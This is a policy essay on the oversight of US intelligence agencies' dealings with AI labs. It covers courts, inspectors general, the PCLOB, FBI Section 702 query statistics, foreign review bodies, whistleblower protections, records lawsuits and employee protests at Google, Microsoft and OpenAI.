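If an NSA official telephoned a lab and asked it to hold back a paper on code-breaking, a court would have even less to examine. The surveillance court rules on government applications and on disputes over orders and directives. The call would produce none of these, and it isn't surveillance. An ordinary federal court could hear a complaint about the call, but only if somebody brought one.

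| Who might sue | What they could argue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | The NSA coerced it into silence | It agreed, and it may want to keep the agency's goodwill |
| The researcher who wrote the paper | The government suppressed protected speech | The researcher's employer made the decision |
| A bank that relies on the weak encryption | It needed to know about the danger | It has no general right to see a lab's unpublished research |

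Two Supreme Court cases from 2024 show how much these claims depend on proof of government pressure. The court let the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it. But it rejected a suit by social media users who said federal officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts, because the users could not connect their own losses to particular officials' requests. A researcher would have a reasonable case with an email in which the NSA threatened the lab, but probably not with only a secondhand account of a friendly phone call.

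Anthropic got its court rulings because the Pentagon had punished it openly and the company wanted to challenge the punishment. A lab that cooperates willingly has no injury to sue over, so courts are less likely to review closer partnerships.

Judges have more chance to review how agencies use data. The surveillance court approves the rules for searching Section 702 data, so it could ask how a lab's model chooses search terms and whether anyone records its searches. It has no similar role for data that the NSA collects abroad under Executive Order 12333. If a lab voluntarily gave an agency its users' chats, the users might be able to sue under the 1986 privacy law. But they would first have to find out, and courts have not settled how far that law covers chatbots.

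The government could also go to court. In 1979 it asked a judge to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. After hearing both sides, the judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later when another publication printed similar material. The NSA can informally ask a lab to keep a discovery secret without having to convince a judge, but to force the lab it would probably need either a specific legal power or a court order of this kind, which judges rarely grant.

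Congress could close this gap by making any government request to withhold research expire after 30 days unless a judge approves it. The surveillance court already has secure facilities and cleared staff, but its judges are more familiar with wiretaps than with mathematics, so it would need technical advisers. It would also need an advocate to argue for publication when the lab doesn't want to. Labs might welcome the rule because a judge's order would protect them from suspicion that they had agreed to withhold research in return for a contract.

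## Inspectors general and independent review bodies

Inspectors general and review boards can start an investigation on their own, whereas courts can act only when somebody brings a case and congressional committees seldom act without a tip. The law gives these bodies standing access to secret files and a duty to report what they find, so they could examine a phone call between the NSA and a lab even if nobody had complained about it. But most of them cannot order an agency to change anything, so their influence depends on who acts on their reports.

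### How an inspector general works

Congress created most of these offices through the Inspector General Act of 1978. In the large departments, the president nominates inspectors general and the Senate confirms them. The law requires the president to choose them for integrity and ability, regardless of party. Inspectors general hire their own staff, read the department's records and can subpoena documents from companies. Twice a year they report to the head of the department, who has 30 days to send the report to Congress and may add comments but not rewrite it.

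The president can remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case. The CIA director and the defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, but they must tell Congress when they do.

The CIA had an inspector general from 1952, but the agency's director chose who held the job. In 1986, the public learned that Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had restricted aid to them. Congressional investigators found important facts about the CIA's role that its inspector general had missed. Congress therefore passed a law in 1989 requiring the president to nominate the inspector general, the Senate to confirm the nominee, and the inspector general to report to the intelligence committees. In 2014, an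 inspector general appointed under these stronger rules found that CIA employees had improperly accessed a Senate committee's files.

### Phone company employees inside the FBI

The Justice Department's inspector general uncovered an arrangement much like the informal cooperation between agencies and AI labs. After the September 11 attacks, three phone companies placed employees in an FBI office to answer requests for call records quickly. Between 2003 and 2006, FBI staff gave these employees more than 700 "exigent letters", in which they typically claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had asked for a subpoena. Agents also made requests by email, by phone and on sticky notes.

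FBI lawyers knew of the letters by the end of 2004 but tried to fix the paperwork instead of ending the practice. In 2006 Congress ordered the inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review the FBI's demands for records. Fine exposed the letters in March 2007, and the FBI banned them the same month. A fuller report in 2010 described how the FBI had obtained reporters' phone records without the approval its rules required.

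No court could have reviewed these requests in advance, because they produced no order, but Fine's staff could still read the emails and question the agents. The correction took about four years from the first letters and began with a law requiring an inspector general's review. If Anthropic engineers do work inside the NSA, as press reports suggest, the NSA's inspector general could examine that arrangement in the same way.

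### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet departments. The Independent reported that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". One of them was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had earlier been the NSA's first Senate-confirmed inspector general.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law by removing them without the required notice, but she refused to reinstate them. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* recounts that at an earlier hearing she worried reinstatement would achieve little, because the president could immediately put them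 on leave and then remove them with proper notice. She postponed a decision on back pay. Unless a higher court disagrees, a president who ignores the notice rule risks little more than an order for back pay.

The offices still exist, and most of their staff are civil servants who kept their jobs. Trump did not fire the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office published a detailed review of FBI surveillance in October 2025. The same month, the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as inspector general for the intelligence community as a whole. These offices can still do serious work, but an inspector general who investigates why officials asked a lab to stop its research now knows that the president can fire them by email.

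### A board without a quorum

PCLOB, the board that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties, has five seats with six-year terms, and no more than three members can belong to one party. The board can read any relevant file and interview officials, and it must publish as much of its work as classification rules allow. Its 2014 report on the NSA's telephone records programme helped to discredit the programme. But the board can only advise, and its focus on terrorism probably excludes the NSA's tests of models' hacking ability.

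In January 2025 Trump removed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that without a quorum of three, the board cannot open or close projects, although its staff can continue work that members had already approved.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had once led the surveillance court, ruled that the removals were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July, then paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025). That decision, in a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, ended removal protections at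 independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026).

LeBlanc can still argue that a purely advisory board differs from a commission that makes rules and sues companies. But the statute does not expressly restrict removal, so he must also show that Congress meant to protect the members. In November 2026, James was still urging the appeals court to side with the members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

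A victory would not by itself restore the board's three-member quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten's was due to expire in January 2025, the month Trump removed him, and the law would have let him stay only until January 2026. The board would therefore have only two members, LeBlanc and Williams.

The staff have still produced useful work. On 2 April 2026 they published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a project that members had approved in December 2024, and they persuaded the agencies to declassify some of the facts in it. But no quorum voted on the report's conclusions, and the board cannot open a new inquiry into how agencies use the labs' models.

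The vacancies also affect Europe. LeBlanc told Just Security that an agreement on sending Europeans' personal data to the United States had relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI's searches of Section 702 data are an unusually well-measured test of oversight by several bodies. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), department lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. Some FBI staff fundamentally misunderstood the rule that a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Many errors came from "batch jobs", which run many search terms at once, so one mistake could produce thousands of improper searches.

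In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. The violations continued, and a court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that the FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The most important changes came in stages:

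- From summer 2021, staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Before that, the system included the data unless they opted out.
- From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches.
- From 2022, staff needed approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures, and had to complete training every year.
- From 2023, they had to write down a reason before searching for an American, and faced escalating penalties for careless errors.
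- From April 2024, a supervisor or lawyer had to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department had to audit each one within 180 days.

The number of searches fell steeply, but officials also changed how they counted them. They originally counted every search. They now count each search term only once per year, however often staff use it, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

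| Year to 30 November | Every search | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Just under 3 million |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not published | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not published | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Not published | 7,413 |

The new method makes the 2022 figure about 40% smaller, so comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 exaggerates the fall. The totals count search terms rather than people, so one American's name, phone number and three email addresses would count as five. If a batch contains one American's name and 49 foreigners' names, the FBI also counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

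Reform also explains less of the largest drop than it seems to. Searches fell by 93% between the first and second halves of 2021, when the opt-in rule took effect. But PCLOB's staff found that one user ran nearly all the searches in the first half, in a few large batches, while looking for possible victims of a Russian hacking campaign. The later drops are better evidence that the FBI changed its habits.

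### Fewer searches and better searches

An office can protect more people's privacy by running fewer searches without getting better at applying the rules. If 5% of its searches are improper both before and after the change, cutting the total from 100,000 to 5,000 reduces the number of improper searches from 5,000 to 250.

The FBI seems to have improved on both measures. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans followed the rules in the year after April 2024. At that rate, the FBI would have made about 100 improper searches in 2025. Most of the errors the auditors found were administrative, such as typing mistakes. Earlier error rates came from samples of 20 to 30 field offices, so nobody can say exactly how much compliance improved.

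Some of the decline in searches may be harmful. Justice Department officials suggested that staff were avoiding searches because of paperwork, constant audits and fear of punishment for a simple mistake. They also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead. Reading a foreign target's whole mailbox may expose far more of Americans' messages than searching for one name, but it does not count as a search. But searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the rise to operational need and greater familiarity with the rules but had not formally studied the causes.

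The count also omits some searches. The filtering tool that Justice Department lawyers discovered in 2024 had been part of an FBI system since 2014. It let an agent pick a person from a list of those in contact with a target and read that person's messages, without a recorded reason or approval. PCLOB's staff judged the privacy risk minimal because the agent could almost always have found the same messages in the original results. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown, so the apparent decline is not a success.

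PCLOB's staff are right that the filter rarely gave agents new messages. But picking one American out of thousands of results is the kind of step the rules require an agent to justify. Filtered searches are unlikely to cancel out a fall from 57,094 to 5,518, but nobody can prove that without records.

The FBI rebuilt the tool in 2025 so that it recorded each search. But in April 2026 the Brennan Center, citing newspaper reports, wrote that the surveillance court had found that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using similar tools. In late November EPIC sued to obtain the court's opinion.

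Several overseers contributed to the improvement. Justice Department lawyers found most of the errors, the court pressed for remedies, and Congress made many of them law. The inspector general mainly checked whether the remedies worked, but its 2025 review also had some effect before it was published. According to DOJ OIG, FBI leaders read a draft and then shelved a plan to let supervisors who were not lawyers approve some searches.

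The inspector general warned that one good year does not prove the problem is over. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI planned to merge the office into another division and abolish the post of office director. The office's director resigned the next month.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

American inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) review what an agency has already done. Britain and the Netherlands also require independent approval beforehand. In Britain, a minister signs a warrant for intrusive surveillance, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect, except in an emergency. The commissioners' office also inspects the agencies and has a panel of technical advisers.

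Prior approval works only if the agency tells the judge the truth. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, kept intercepted data for years in systems that did not meet the legal rules on storage and deletion. Judges approved warrants on the assumption that MI5 was following the rules, because it did not fully disclose the problem to the commissioner until 2019. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. Judges who approve AI-assisted surveillance would face the same problem if an agency misdescribed, or did not understand, how its model selected people.

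The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between two bodies. A committee called the TIB must approve the use of the most intrusive powers, and the CTIVD reviews what the agencies then do. The CTIVD can also make binding decisions on complaints. In June 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered both agencies to delete five bulk datasets, a step PCLOB could only have recommended.

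In 2022 the CTIVD also reviewed automated tools that search social media, leaked databases and commercial data together, a practice close to the purchases of commercial data that worried Anthropic. It found that Dutch law lacked adequate safeguards for these tools. Two years later, a temporary law moved some decisions about cyber operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can stop an operation while it is running. Oversight during an operation may suit AI better than a single approval at the start, because an agency can change a model or its instructions every week.

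Canada addressed fragmented oversight in 2019 by creating a single review body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA). Before then, separate bodies reviewed the domestic intelligence service and the signals intelligence agency, and neither could follow an operation from one agency into the other. NSIRA can examine national security work in any federal department and read almost any document except cabinet secrets. Its recommendations are not binding, and it has complained of slow access to files. In January 2026 it emerged that NSIRA was reviewing how Canada's security bodies use and govern AI.

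Canada's model would help most with informal requests to labs. The NSA and the Commerce Department have separate inspectors general, and the White House has none. If all three spoke to a lab, one reviewer with access to all of them could piece together what they had said.

The European Union's AI Act does not fill these gaps for its members because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The Dutch bodies therefore have to rely on Dutch intelligence law when they examine an agency's model.

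### Could a reviewer inspect a lab?

American reviewers already have some power over labs. An inspector general can subpoena a company's documents and electronic data if an investigation of the agency requires them, and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can ask the attorney general to subpoena a company, but only if a majority of its members agree, which is not currently possible. Neither has a general right to enter a lab and examine its research.

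The Pentagon's contracts may add little oversight. The law on prototype agreements requires a clause letting the Government Accountability Office examine a company's records, but generally only if payments exceed $5 million. The labs' 2025 awards had ceilings far above that amount, but the recorded value of OpenAI's award was below it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clause applied.

Inspectors general would need access to the model as well as to documents. Suppose an analyst used a model in September and got the answer that an American was probably helping a foreign spy. An inspector general trying to explain that answer the following March would need the analyst's prompt, the messages the model retrieved, any standing instructions the agency had given it, the answer, and the same version of the model. If the lab had replaced that version in November, the new one might give a different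 answer, and nobody could tell whether the original answer was a mistake or was based on evidence the reviewer had missed.

A contract could require the agency to log all of this and the lab to keep every model version the agency had used for, say, five years. The logs would be sensitive because they would show whom the agency was investigating, so they should stay on government systems under the inspector general's control. The reviewer could then rerun the case with small changes, such as a different name or nationality, to see what had affected the answer.

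Reviewing how an intelligence agency uses AI models takes people who understand both surveillance law and machine learning. The FBI's internal audit team, which reviews every recorded search for an American, has seven auditors. They can judge a written reason for a search, but testing a model takes different skills. Labs pay far more than the government for people who have them.

### OpenAI's offer to the overseers

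On 18 August 2026 OpenAI offered to help with this shortage. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises oversight bodies in democratic governments $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and other records behind a decision made with AI. These are much the same records the inspector general in the example would need.

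The need is real, and OpenAI knows its own models better than any auditor does, but it also sells to the agencies these bodies oversee. A reviewer might have to decide whether an OpenAI model misled an analyst, or whether the company's safeguards failed, while using OpenAI's software to search for the evidence. If the model under review and the one used for the search shared a weakness, such as misreading slang in a particular language, the search could miss the mistake. An office that relied on free credits from OpenAI might also hesitate to criticise the company.

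OpenAI has included some sensible safeguards. The institutions, not the company, will control the evidence and findings, and officials will judge what is lawful. The tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". If a tool works only with OpenAI's models, officials can't use it to check OpenAI's answers against a rival's. OpenAI also says that only authorised government officials will see the findings, which protects secrets but means the public will have to trust the results unless the institutions publish summaries.

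The sum is small, since dividing it equally among 20 bodies would give each $250,000, roughly the cost of one experienced engineer for a year. Some of it will come as credits that cost OpenAI less than their list price. American agencies generally need legal authority to accept gifts, so some inspectors general may be unable to accept the offer.

Oversight bodies could accept training and technical documents from OpenAI, which they can check and keep, but they should be more careful with its software. Before relying on it, reviewers could plant 50 known errors in a set of old records, count how many the tool finds, and repeat the test with a competitor's model. For any case that involves OpenAI's products, they should use another supplier or a model they run themselves. Congress could pay for this directly, and $5 million a year would add very little to what the agencies spend on the AI these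 bodies oversee.

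## Leaks, whistleblowers, records requests and staff protest

Inspectors general and congressional committees often need someone inside an agency or a company to tell them where to look. American law gives insiders some protection when they tell the right officials, but almost none when they give secrets to a reporter. Outsiders can request government records, and a lab's employees can protest against its contracts even when they have not been allowed to read them.

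### Whom a cleared employee may tell

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees. Intelligence staff have different rules, largely because their work is classified, as *Protecting Whistleblowers and Secrets in the Intelligence Community* (D'Isidoro, 2014) explains. In 1998 Congress gave them a separate route for reporting, which *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) sets out step by step.

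An NSA employee or contractor who sees a serious abuse can report it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the agency's director has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the director and follow the director's instructions for protecting secrets. A complaint should reach Congress in about three weeks, but the director usually learns of it first.

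The 1998 law did not forbid agencies to punish people who used this route. President Obama banned such punishment in a 2012 directive, and Congress made the ban law in 2014. It protects employees who report lawbreaking, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or a danger to the public. They can tell a supervisor, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence or a member of either intelligence committee. The ban does not cover disagreement with a policy or a disclosure to a senator who sits only on the Commerce Committee, although that committee oversees CAISI.

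Enforcement of whistleblower protections is weak. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the agency's own inspector general. After that review, the employee can ask for a panel of three other inspectors general, but ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* explains that nobody has a right to one. A panel has 270 days to reach a decision, and the agency's director must consider its recommendations but can reject them. An employee who loses a clearance in retaliation cannot sue.

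In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint intended for Congress, alleging that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. The Justice Department advised that the acting director of national intelligence did not have to forward it because it did not concern an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September, after the deadline. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

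Since 2022 inspectors general have had sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent. That should make it harder for officials to hold back a complaint that the White House asked a lab to stop its research.

CAISI's testers work for the Commerce Department, so they can use the 1989 law and complain to the Office of Special Counsel. In the 2025 fiscal year, that office referred 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. Many of the others may have had little merit, but the office also cut its yearly target from 60 referrals to 20.

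### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the NSA in 2001. He thought the agency's warrantless wiretapping was illegal and that Trailblazer, a project to analyse digital communications, was wasting more than a billion dollars. The agency had passed over ThinThread, a cheaper system designed to hide Americans' identities until a court approved access.

Drake took his concerns to his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. In 2002 three former NSA employees and a House committee staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake became an important witness. The inspector general's report, finished in 2004, supported much of the criticism of Trailblazer, and the NSA abandoned the project in 2006. The public saw the report only in 2011, with most of it blacked out.

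In 2006 Drake also began talking to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He says he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home the next year, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, mainly for keeping classified documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In June 2011 the government dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing an NSA computer. The judge sentenced Drake, who by then was working in an Apple shop, to probation and community service.

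John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department and destroyed documents that could have helped his defence. If he was right, the office meant to protect Drake helped to prosecute him. Drake had also spoken to a reporter, so his case does not prove that using official channels alone leads to prosecution. But other employees could see what had happened to someone who had used those channels.

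### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden has said that Drake's treatment influenced him. In 2013 Snowden was working at an NSA site in Hawaii for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. He says he had raised concerns with colleagues and managers. The NSA said it found only one relevant email, which asked a question about legal authorities.

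DeVine notes that contractors could already use the complaint process, but that Congress did not specifically protect them against reprisals until January 2018. Even perfect protection might have achieved little, because the surveillance court had approved the telephone records programme and the intelligence committees knew about it. An inspector general could therefore have replied that the NSA had permission.

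Some of those overseers objected but could not say why in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, then added, "not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it without revealing a secret. Three months later, the documents Snowden leaked showed the public that it was wrong.

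The disclosures led to the end of the NSA's bulk telephone records programme, the appointment of outside advocates at the surveillance court and the publication of more of the court's opinions. In 2014 Obama limited how agencies could use data they collected in bulk and gave foreigners some protection. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of the disclosures.

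Officials say the disclosures did great damage. Clapper said terrorists had changed how they communicated, and in 2016 he said the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. That year the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence work unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden disputes the number, and journalists published only a small share of what he gave them.

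The public cannot check most of these claims of harm, because the evidence is classified. But some harm is visible, as in January 2014, when the New York Times posted a badly redacted document that exposed an NSA employee's name and an intelligence target. The spread of encryption is harder to count as a loss, since it also protects ordinary users from criminals and foreign spies.

Snowden lives in Russia and faces US charges that carry up to 30 years in prison. Two of the charges are under the Espionage Act, which does not let defendants argue that their disclosures benefited the public.

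### An engineer with a clearance

Suppose a lab's engineer has a top secret clearance and helps NSA analysts use the company's model. She sees them using it to trace Americans who have no connection to a foreign target. She can tell the NSA's inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee, and since 2018 federal law has forbidden the lab to fire her for it. According to ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts*, the ban applies even if an NSA official asks the lab to punish her, unless the official has the power to order it and gives the lab no choice. Agencies also may not retaliate by revoking her clearance, which she needs for her job.

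A lab whistleblower's protection depends on the lab's relationship with the agency. According to PolicyRisk's *Prohibited Personnel Practices in the Intelligence Community*, the law on personnel decisions covers employees of contractors to the NSA, the CIA and several other agencies, but not the FBI.

| What the engineer is doing | Her federal protection |
|---|---|
| Working at the NSA under a contract between the agency and her lab | The 2018 law, enforced through inspectors general |
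| Working at a military command under a Pentagon agreement | A separate law for defence contractors' staff, which lets them sue, though it may not cover the labs' prototype agreements |
| Working on research that the lab stopped after an informal request, with no contract | Probably neither law |

The engineer in the last row might know the most about the informal requests that worry critics. Congress did not fill this gap in its latest intelligence act. The table of contents of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which includes that act, lists no section on whistleblowers.

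She will also have signed nondisclosure agreements. The government's agreement binds her for life, but its text preserves her right to report wrongdoing to Congress and inspectors general. If she wrote a book without submitting it for review, the government could claim the earnings, as it did with more than $5 million that Snowden earned from a memoir and speeches.

Her agreement with the lab may be more intimidating than it is enforceable. A 2016 law lets employees give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected crime. Ordinary federal contracts also bar companies from using nondisclosure agreements to stop staff from reporting fraud to the government. The labs' prototype agreements contain such a clause only if the parties added it.

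Few employees will want to test those limits in court. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product. OpenAI says the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Outsiders can seldom establish why a company fired someone, which weakens any law that depends on proving retaliation.

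### California's law and the federal bill

In September 2025, California passed the first state whistleblower protections written for employees of frontier labs, as part of its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since 1 January 2026, the act has protected staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if the lab breaks the act or creates a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The largest labs must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company.

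This law would give the engineer at the NSA little protection, because she helps customers use a model rather than assessing its risks, and because unlawful surveillance rarely causes deaths. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not settle a dispute about what an agency may lawfully do. California's older whistleblower law is broader and protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. But neither state law lets her give classified information to an official who isn't cleared to receive it.

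Congress may override the state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed the bill without protecting whistleblowers, lab employees could lose state protection before they gained a federal replacement.

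In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill for a federal replacement, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), with support from both parties. It would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Grassley argued in his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that labs' nondisclosure agreements deter staff from going to the government. The bill would apply whether or not the lab had an intelligence contract, so it could help the engineer whose research stopped after an informal request. It would almost certainly not excuse her from the rules on classified information.

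A Senate committee received the bill the day Grassley introduced it and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the federal proposals. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### What a records lawsuit can find

Anyone, even without an inside source, can request a record from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The agency must release it unless an exemption applies. If only part of the record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part, as Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) points out. A requester who gets no proper answer can sue.

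With help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept requested the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It asked for final, signed documents and excluded drafts, which was sensible because agencies can usually withhold drafts as part of their internal deliberations. The Pentagon released more than 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements and later changes to them.

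The government heavily blacked out many pages, removing descriptions of what it had added to the companies' work. The Intercept reports that the government cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks but not the other companies' equivalents, which could show whether OpenAI's limits were unusual.

The lawsuit also led to the release of the disputed OpenAI document about models with "minimal refusal rates". The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was final, then withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested it might be a draft. He told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full account of the mistake, but then stopped answering. If it was a draft, the public learned what the Pentagon had asked for only because officials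 released the wrong file.

Other requesters have been less successful. The Air Force Research Laboratory answered a request about a test of generative AI with page after page of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that she had asked the Pentagon's suppliers to publish their contracts themselves, though they could refuse.

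Intelligence agencies can withhold much more than the Pentagon's contracting offices can. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities, and later laws excuse it and the CIA from searching many operational files. There are good reasons for this, since a list of files on a foreign ministry would reveal that the ministry was a target. But the same rules also cover dealings with American companies. In 2010, after hackers in China broke into Google, the Electronic Privacy Information Center requested records of the company's contacts with the NSA. The agency refused to confirm or deny that any existed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2012. A request for the NSA's emails with OpenAI about cryptography would probably get the same answer.

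Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) takes a more promising approach. In September the group sued two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau to obtain federal rules that apparently include the unpublished framework for testing AI models. None of those bodies has the NSA's special exemption, so they may have to defend each deletion on narrower grounds. Labs do not have to answer records requests.

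### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to sort through drone footage. Google supplied software that labelled objects such as cars, buildings and people. When employees learned of the contract in early 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter stating that "Google should not be in the business of war" (*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). About a dozen resigned.

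That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both bans in February 2025. The protest had kept them in place for about six years and eight months, longer than some safeguards passed by Congress have lasted. By May 2026, Google had accepted "any lawful use" of its AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

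Other companies took over the work on Maven, so the Pentagon never had to give it up. Military leaders later credited the project with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* found that officials had deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including one for Maven worth $142 million.

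### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the new report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to look again, and on 25 September it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

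Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. Its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, supported parts of the reporting. A lab could use its records in a similar way. A sudden jump in an agency's use of a model might reveal a new surveillance programme, even if the lab could not read the prompts. This would not work if the model ran on a government network that did not send usage data to the lab.

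Employees had campaigned against Microsoft's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and the company fired several who had protested on its premises. It withdrew the services only after journalists supplied details that staff did not have. Microsoft has not announced restoring the services, so the decision seems to have lasted more than a year. But the company kept other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings within days of the first story, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

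### Staff responses to the Pentagon deals

As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached in February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to keep the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal in March. Employees of both companies then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that AI-powered mass domestic surveillance threatens democracy, according to Briefly's *Anthropic sues US over blacklisting*.

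OpenAI added its stronger wording on surveillance within days of announcing the deal. Staff pressure may have helped, but customers and reporters were also objecting, and OpenAI did not attribute the change to its employees. As far as the public knows, the wording has remained in place for nine months. Google's staff did not stop the company from accepting terms much broader than the ones they had defeated in 2018.

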